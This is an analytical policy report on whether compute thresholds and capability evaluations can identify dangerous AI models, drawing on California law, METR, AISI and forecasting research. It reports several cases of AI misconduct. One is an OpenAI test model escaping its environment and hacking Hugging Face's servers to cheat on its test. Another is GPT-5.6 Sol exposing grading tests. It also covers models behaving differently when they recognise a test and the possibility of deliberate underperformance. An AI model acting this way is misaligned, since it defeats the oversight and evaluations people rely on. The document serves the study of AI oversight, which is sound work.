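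### Whether new dangers still appear in the largest runs first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of improved methods in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A small developer can reach an existing ability with less compute, which they call the access effect. But the developer with the most compute can use the same methods to go further than before, which they call the performance effect. New abilities should therefore still appear first among those who spend the most on compute, even as older abilities spread.

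Suppose one developer trains its models with 10^27 FLOP and another with 10^25, and a dangerous ability would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. If neither developer gets more chips and training efficiency triples every year, the large developer reaches the ability after about a year and a half and the small one after 5.7 years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, they reach it after about 0.9 and 3.5 years, respectively. Faster progress brings both dates forward and narrows the gap, but the large developer still gets there first.

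Ranking models' capability by training compute assumes that their developers have equally good methods. A developer with a hundredth of another's compute would need methods more than a hundred times as efficient to overtake it, which is unlikely. But some leading models differ in compute by a factor of only two or three, and a modest lead in methods can easily outweigh that.

The same reasoning explains why compute can look like an excellent guide to ability in one comparison and a poor one in another. Suppose ability rises with the logarithm of compute, and that differences in methods add scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about three. Across all models, from tiny to huge, compute might have a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. If compute and methods vary independently, the correlation between compute and ability is

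1.5 / √(1.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.95.

Among the leading models, compute might vary by only 0.3 powers of ten, or a factor of two. The correlation then falls to

0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.51.

Training compute accounts for about 90% of the variation in capability across all models, but only about a quarter of the variation among frontier models. A regulator can therefore rely on compute to exclude university projects and most start-ups, but not to rank the year's best models by how dangerous they are.

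No one seems to have published the correlation between training compute and dangerous capability for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Their developers rarely disclose training totals, so calculating it would require outside estimates. Cohere's primer charts models submitted to a public leaderboard since April 2022, and those with fewer than 13 billion parameters often match or beat larger ones. But the chart ends in 2024, shows parameters instead of training operations, and measures general performance instead of dangerous capability. For more recent models, the evidence consists of a few individual cases.

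GPT-5 is the clearest exception to the rule that more compute makes a more capable model. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found that it could gain more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another enormous pre-training run. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at most tasks. As a precaution, OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning version as having reached the High level for biological and chemical weapons, whereas it had rated GPT-4.5 only medium under an earlier version of its framework.

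Epoch had to estimate both totals, and it expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had scaled up the new kind of training. Even so, GPT-5 is strong evidence against the idea that a new danger will always appear first in the largest run. It does less to weaken Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument, which was about the developers that invest most in compute. OpenAI was one of those, and it could afford to train both models. But a threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to individual models, so a regulator can monitor the right company and still miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

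In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped establish the scaling laws for language models, said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law excludes most of the models that one of the leading developers released that year.

If McCandlish is right, the 10^26 FLOP threshold that the Biden administration chose in 2023 doesn't yet cover most of Anthropic's new models, and legislators have more reason to worry about missing dangerous models than about flagging harmless ones. Hardly anyone would have predicted this in 2023. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler estimated, the largest training run would have grown from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to about 4 × 10^27 by the end of 2026, or 40 times the threshold. Ball expected a fixed threshold of 10^26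 to end up covering much of the industry.

McCandlish's "most" allows for exceptions, which may include the most dangerous models. He gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude Opus 5.5, which reached Anthropic's CB-1 level for chemical and biological weapons, is above or below the line. If it is below, the line has missed a model that Anthropic considers dangerous enough to need special safeguards. If every Claude model at CB-1 is above, the line has picked out the right models.

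McCandlish didn't explain what he was counting either. If he meant only pre-training, some of these models could still be above California's threshold, which also includes compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

California's law makes up for some of the models its compute threshold misses, because a developer with even one model above the threshold is subject to the law. But according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the developer must publish a report on capabilities and safety tests only for models above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore be subject to the law without having to publish this report for most of its releases.

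### What kept the Hugging Face attack outside California's law

McCandlish also says that a review by California found the 10^26 threshold had kept incidents like the Hugging Face attack outside the state's law. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI with reduced safeguards in an environment the company believed was isolated. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the AI found ways to connect to the internet without human direction, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was seeking secret information that would help it cheat on the test.

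The review is most likely *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report behind the recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November. The California Government Operations Agency published it on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An earlier expert report for the state objected to relying on size. Its writers also wanted to consider risk evaluations and how widely a model's effects would spread, according to Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. But that report came out in June 2025, a year before the attack.

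In 2026 California was mainly concerned with what counts as an incident. When Newsom ordered the new recommendations in September, he asked how to make companies report more kinds of incidents, including loss of control like that seen in the recent hackings. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the existing law sets a high bar for reporting, and advocates of regulation wanted to lower it to cover such attacks.

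The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations in three main points. None mentions the compute threshold, though one includes wider incident reporting. Jefferson Public Radio's longer list also omits the threshold, but includes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

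The law's definition of a critical safety incident would probably have excluded the attack whatever the size of the model. As National Law Review summarises it, the definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which for a cyberattack means roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than that isn't reportable on either ground. But the definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls, and a lawyer might argue that escaping from a test environment to cheat on the test qualifies.

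The compute threshold may have been a further obstacle, because the duty to report applies only to incidents involving frontier models. If OpenAI had trained the AI with 10^27 FLOP, it could still have argued that the attack didn't meet the definition of an incident. If it had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the law wouldn't have covered the attack even with a much broader definition of an incident. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold made a difference, because OpenAI doesn't normally publish how much compute it uses for training. McCandlish may have had better information, or a specific passage of the report in mind, but the threshold is unlikely to have been the only reason.

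OpenAI also seems to have thought that the definition was the problem. After the attack, it asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, companies would have to look for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. OpenAI kept the term "frontier models", which California defines by the 10^26 line, so its amendment wouldn't have covered the attack that prompted it if the AI had been below that line. This is only a hint that the AI was above the line, though, because OpenAI may have been using the term loosely.

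The attack also isn't good evidence that training compute has stopped tracking danger, since it came from one of the companies with the most computing power, as Pilz, Heim and Brown would have predicted. It is more of a problem for Ball, who doubted that a threshold covering only the largest companies would add much, because those companies already take safety seriously and test their models extensively. OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face during one of those tests. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25, as some have proposed, would bring more models under the law, but it wouldn't require a company to report a similar break-in unless the state also changed the definition of an incident.

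## Can test results be trusted as a measure of capability?

Training compute thresholds miss some dangerous models, so a regulator who wants to catch them has to rely on tests. But passing a test is much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failing is that it lacks one, because a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools, or stopped too soon.

Successes can also mislead, for instance if a model remembered the answer from its training text or cheated. But testers can review what the model did to check whether it solved the task, whereas they can't review attempts that nobody made. Careless testing therefore tends to make a model look weaker than it is, so the model can cross a threshold unnoticed.

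### How much ability a test can leave out

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put a number on the gap. They looked at cheap ways to improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator, telling it to reason step by step, or having it write many answers and pick the best. To compare these methods, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement:

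compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C,

where C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute it would have taken to match the improved model's score through training alone.

Researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, and it then outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on mathematics and factual questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so learning to use tools was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The extra training took only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and usually took less than 1% as much compute as the original training. A tester who leaves out such a method is in effect testing a model trained with less than a fifth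 of the compute. Because someone may find a better method later, Davidson and colleagues treat any test result as a lower bound.

These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers who introduce a method tend to report the benchmarks on which it does best. A large gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular benchmark. By their calculation, fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions was equivalent to using more than 3,900 times the compute when people rated how well it followed them, but it produced no gain on many other language tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the same fivefold figure but repeats it from an existing review, so it doesn't count as a second measurement.

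Developers now build many of these methods into their models, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are now studying how much a model gains from working longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI many more tokens than published tests usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.9 points. These averages are uncertain, especially for FrontierMath, where the sample had only 12 problems.

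Scores on other benchmarks hardly changed, rising 0.3 points on a health benchmark and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems for which testers often already allow up to about 16 million tokens. So a larger token budget doesn't always help, and when it does, the gain depends on how small the usual budget was.

The results also depend on whether the model is told if its answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each one was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. A test that includes such feedback could therefore exaggerate how much a model would help someone make a toxin, because that person, unlike a hacker, can rarely find out quickly whether an attempt worked.

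In cybersecurity, test results depend heavily on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for the most advanced models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with how long the task would take a skilled person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore rules out the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a limit that was adequate last year underestimates capability by more this year.

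*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for converting such gains into training compute. Each tenfold increase in the compute a model uses while working counts as roughly a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training compute. AISI's twentyfold increase in budget would be equivalent to about eight times the training compute (20^0.7). This is within the range that Davidson and colleagues found for rather different methods, but the rule comes with a warning not to rely on it too heavily, because the benefit varies so much between tasks.

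### The software around the model

A model needs a harness, the software that gives it the task, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic studies report AI capabilities, cites work by METR showing that on some tasks, better elicitation changed the results much more than switching model versions.

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from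 a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none". That is 34 points higher than its score with the Standard harness at full effort, so most of the difference came from what the harness preserved between moves.

OpenAI had the same problem with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, so customers had a more capable system than the one the benchmark measured.

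ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The higher score matters more for a capability threshold, since a criminal will use whichever setup works best. But two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same setup. According to The Next Web, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness for both, the rise was still large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

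OpenAI had a commercial reason to find out why Sol's scores were so low, and it put the 99.9% in its announcement of Astra. A company whose model has just scored below a danger threshold has much less reason to look for a better harness.

### What counts as a success

When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its submissions that exposed the grading tests, and in another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

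| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the results | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Scoring it as a success credits the model with days or weeks of engineering when it only found a way to avoid the work (though finding one takes some hacking skill). Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's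 original chart as four months, and at that rate a 24-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

Even with an agreed scoring rule, a small number of runs leaves a lot to chance. If a model succeeds in a proportion p of n runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for its true success rate, is

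(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 runs | 11% to 60% |
| 30 successes in 100 runs | 22% to 40% |
| 0 successes in 10 runs | 0% to 28% |
| 0 successes in 100 runs | 0% to 4% |

Three successes in ten attempts and 30 in 100 both give a success rate of 30%, but only the second result rules out a true rate of 50%. A developer would need 16 failures in a row to show that a model's success rate is below a cut-off of 20%, so ten are not enough. To rule out a rate of 1%, which could matter if an attacker can try thousands of times, the developer would need about 380 failures in a row.

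The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated attempts at the same task often aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a developer's 100 runs consist of ten tasks attempted ten times each, and the model either always passes or always fails each task. The runs then provide only as much information as ten independent observations, and the interval is back to 11–60%. The interval also doesn't cover elicitation error. A thousand runs with a bad harness would give a very precise estimate of the model's success rate with that harness, which could understate what the model can do.

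### Tests that run out and tests with mistakes

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the task set it used until November 2026. It had enlarged that set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of tasks and on the curve fitted to them. As a result, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less (METR, 2026).

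AISI has reached the same limit in cybersecurity. The longest task in its set of narrow hacking tests would take a person 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI's 14-hour estimate for larger token budgets is therefore longer than any task in the set. This is less of a problem for thresholds well below the limit, since a model that nearly always completes 12-hour tasks has passed a four-hour threshold, but these tests can't be used to determine whether it has passed a 40-hour threshold.

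In November, METR replaced its chart with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such tasks leave models more room to improve, but people have to score them, and other judges might have been more generous.

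Some benchmarks also contain errors. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only 84%. Only a model that had memorised the expected answers could have reached a threshold of 90%. Memorisation was possible, because OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

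### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI on a training method meant to stop models from covertly breaking rules. The trained models broke rules covertly much less often. But they often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found that the more aware of this models were, the better they behaved. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would remain when a model believed it wasn't being tested.

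That study was about how models behave, but a model that recognises a test of its abilities might also do worse on purpose, so its score would not reflect what it can do. This need not be common to be a problem, because a deliberate failure and a genuine one produce the same score. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, though the cheating METR found was aimed at higher scores.

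Testers can look for signs of deliberate failure in the reasoning a model writes out. METR (2025) used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident in the results. Reviewing a model's reasoning depends on that reasoning reflecting what the model is doing, so the decline in monitorability that InfoQ reported for Astra makes this check less reliable.

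### From a test to real harm

A model can score well on a test and still be of little use for the activity the test represents. METR (2026) found that time horizons were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most work, and a program can usually check the result. Models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

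Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extend a benchmark trend to automating entire research projects. It is a weaker reason to doubt hacking tests, because much of a hacker's work is as clearly defined as a benchmark task, and the attacker either gets into the computer or doesn't.

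The gap between test results and actual harm is probably widest in biology, where a novice has to do physical work as well as know the right answers. In a 2025 randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to working with viruses, some with AI models and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without.

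If the two groups were about the same size, that is four successes against five. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The trial is therefore evidence against a rise of 15 points, the threshold used as an example earlier, but AI could still have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The models also dated from mid-2025, and the novices may not have known how to use them effectively, so even an uplift trial can have elicitation error.

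### What testers can do about it

AISI addresses tight token budgets by testing a model at several budgets and reporting how its success rate rises. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound. AISI is also trying to find the smallest budget beyond which more tokens don't let a model do harder tasks, and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. These methods address one kind of elicitation error, but a model with all the tokens it can use may still score too low because it has the wrong tools.

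Davidson and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin, for example by lowering the success rate that counts as a pass. A margin can compensate for any error that makes a model look weaker, as long as it is larger than the error. Suppose a developer considers a 16-hour hacking horizon dangerous and decides to act at eight hours. On AISI's figures, a leading model has a two-hour horizon with a small budget and a 14-hour horizon with a large one, so a developer that tested it with the small budget would do nothing. To catch this model, the developer would have to act at two hours, an eighth of the dangerous level. Because newer models gain more from larger budgets, the developer would also have to keep measuring the gap and widening the margin.

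Using several tests reduces the effect of faulty questions, odd scoring rules and chance, because these are unlikely to affect every test in the same way. If each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that a bad harness keeps the model from showing the ability on all three, or that the model recognises all three as tests, they will all miss it at least 10% of the time. A developer therefore gains more from varying the harness, the testers and the type of test than from adding another benchmark of the same kind.

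A developer can also treat a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out, as OpenAI did with Astra. This works well when a test has run out of hard tasks or had too few runs, because uncertainty then leads to more caution. Taken literally, however, the rule would put almost every model over the threshold. One of METR's intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol extends to 11,400 hours, about five and a half years of full-time work, which would exceed nearly any threshold stated in hours. METR drew on other evidence to reach a more sensible conclusion, so a developer that adopts this rule needs to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to rule out a capability. The rule also does not protect against a poor test that produces a low score with little apparent uncertainty.

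Outside evaluators reduce the temptation to stop looking once a model has scored below the threshold. They can't correct for a test that is too short or a poor proxy for capability, and their independence can be limited. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

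METR had much more access at Anthropic, where it spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. METR's range includes values below a doubling, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on who bears the burden of proof. Readers can't settle this themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

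Published standards could at least make weak testing easier to spot. METR (2025) contributed to two. STREAM sets out what a company should disclose to show that its evaluations are rigorous, starting with those for chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. If a company has to publish its token budget, harness and scoring rule along with a low score, other specialists can tell whether it gave the model a fair chance.

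## Which approach gives warning in time?

Even an accurate test gives poor warning if nobody can run it until the model is already doing harm. Training compute has an advantage because a developer can estimate it before training starts. If the developer books its chips three months ahead and then trains for three months, a regulator that asks for notice when the chips are booked has six months before anyone can use the finished model. The regulator can use that time to question the plan or demand better security, although it knows only that a large model is coming.

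A response-based measure requires a model to test. A developer that wants results before the final model exists can train smaller models by the same method and extend the trend in their scores. It can also test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Small models can provide an earlier forecast because they can be trained before the main run begins. Checkpoints are closer to the finished model, but one may already have the dangerous ability when it is tested.

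### Extending the curve from smaller models

To forecast a score, a developer fits a curve to the results of its smaller models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, use

−ln(score) = A / C^α,

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants that they fit separately for each benchmark. If a model scores 20% with a certain amount of compute and 40% with ten times as much, the left-hand side falls from 1.61 to 0.92, which is 57% of its earlier value. Another tenfold increase should reduce it to 57% again, or 0.52, which corresponds to a score of about 59%.

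The Apple researchers fitted their curves to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their average error over 12 benchmarks was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of mathematical word problems. The predictions are accurate enough to be useful, and they extend slightly beyond the sixfold interval that Google DeepMind once aimed for between tests.

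However, their largest run used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the American threshold of 10^26. They also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. So their method works only once an ability has begun to show.

OpenAI extended a trend much further for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it used models with about a thousandth of the compute to forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems. The forecast was for the average over many problems, and on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones.

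### The dispute over sudden abilities

Extrapolation fails if small models show no sign of an ability that a larger one has. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and call such abilities emergent. GPT-3 models, for example, solved almost no simple arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores rose sharply.

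Another case was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and a later model, Chinchilla, did no better than chance, even with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly similar design, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it beat chance. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted that PaLM would fail too.

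Such surprises are a particular problem for safety because general progress is so predictable. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this combination as a source of risk. Developers can be confident that a larger model will be better overall, which encourages them to build it, but they can't be sure which specific abilities it will have.

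Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. An addition problem usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model independently gets each of L digits right with probability p, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^L. As p rises steadily, p^L stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

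"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that the GPT-3 models' arithmetic improved gradually with size when scored by the number of wrong digits instead of by whether the whole answer was right. With more test problems, even the small models sometimes got the whole answer right, which earlier tests had been too short to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

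This explanation is convincing for many of the reported jumps, but the jumps can still be dangerous. If a harmful task succeeds only when every step is right, the danger can arrive abruptly even though the model has been improving gradually at the individual steps. Giving partial credit for those steps may reveal the danger earlier.

Response-based measures may not always give warning in time. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their loss with their scores on 12 sets of tasks. On eight, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were examination questions and mathematical problems, the models performed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the examination questions, the researchers also measured the probability that the models gave to the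 correct answer, which allows partial credit, but this too began to improve only at about the same loss.

Du and colleagues also found that models of different sizes performed similarly at the same loss. A developer that knew the critical loss for a dangerous ability could therefore watch for it during training, but would have to learn that value from a model that had already passed it. Their figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text, tokenizer and model design.

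Researchers still disagree about whether abilities emerge suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested. Until it is settled, a developer shouldn't assume that the next model will score zero because earlier models did.

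### How well forecasts have done

Many abilities are hard to forecast even when they don't appear suddenly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, improved suddenly, was noisy, or showed no trend. The same benchmark could also follow a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's.

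The Apple researchers found much more regular trends, but their runs shared the same training data, model design and ratio of tokens to parameters. A company forecasting its next model is in a similar position if it plans to change only the scale. If it changes its data or adds a new kind of training, the old trend may no longer hold, and the biggest surprises are likely to come from such changes.

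*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to the wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. On one set of science questions, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer rose consistently with compute for about 90% of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). But a model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. If the correct answer goes from 10% to 20% while a wrong one goes from 5% to 25%, the larger model fails a question that the smaller one passed. When the researchers measured the correct answer's probability relative to the other options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong.

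*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its scores and losses at earlier checkpoints. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. This could help a company decide whether to continue a training run, but it can't help anyone decide whether to start one because it needs data from the run.

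People outside the companies usually have neither the small models nor the checkpoints, so they have to rely on public results. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of predicting benchmark scores for 38 models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, each time fitting the curve only to earlier models. Measured responses predicted scores better than compute did, with a typical error of 6.8 percentage points using a model's results on other benchmarks and 10.2 using its training compute.

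They also forecast that by January 2026 the best AI agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, with a simple setup and 87% with the best available elicitation. The 33-point gap shows how much a forecast depends on the effort testers will put in. Because some of the benchmark's tests are faulty, a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%, which is below the higher forecast.

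### A 32-step attack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which a model has to take over in 32 steps. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, and stops at its first failure, then

chance of completing the attack = p^32,

average number of steps completed = p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p).

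| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 96% | 17.5 | 27% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

The average number of steps more than doubles between the first two rows. A tester who counts only completed attacks would probably miss this improvement, because a model that completes 3% of its attacks has about a 70% chance of failing ten times in a row. The success rate at each step rises by only six percentage points between the second and third rows, but completions become eight times as common. By counting steps, a tester can therefore see progress while completions are still at or near zero.

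AISI's results follow this pattern. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview, announced in April, completed an average of 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. Counting only completions would have shown no progress until April, although Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway two months earlier.

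Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of its ten attempts, less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could be partly luck, but the later version also completed AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do. A developer that tests only when it releases a new model could miss a gain like this.

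The results suggest that the independence assumption is too simple. If every step were equally hard, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95% per step and a 22% chance of completing the attack. It would then have had only about a 9% chance of failing all ten times. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps would imply a 46% chance of completing the attack, but AISI observed a rate of 30%. Both differences could be due to chance, but they are also what we would expect if some of the later steps were harder.

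A single hard step can remove most of the warning. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model succeeds at the twelfth only 5% of the time but at each of the others 99.5% of the time. It completes about 12 steps on average and finishes 4% of its attacks. If the next model succeeds at the twelfth step 95% of the time and is otherwise the same, it finishes about 81%. To anticipate this jump, testers would have to start some attempts after the twelfth step and measure how the model does from there.

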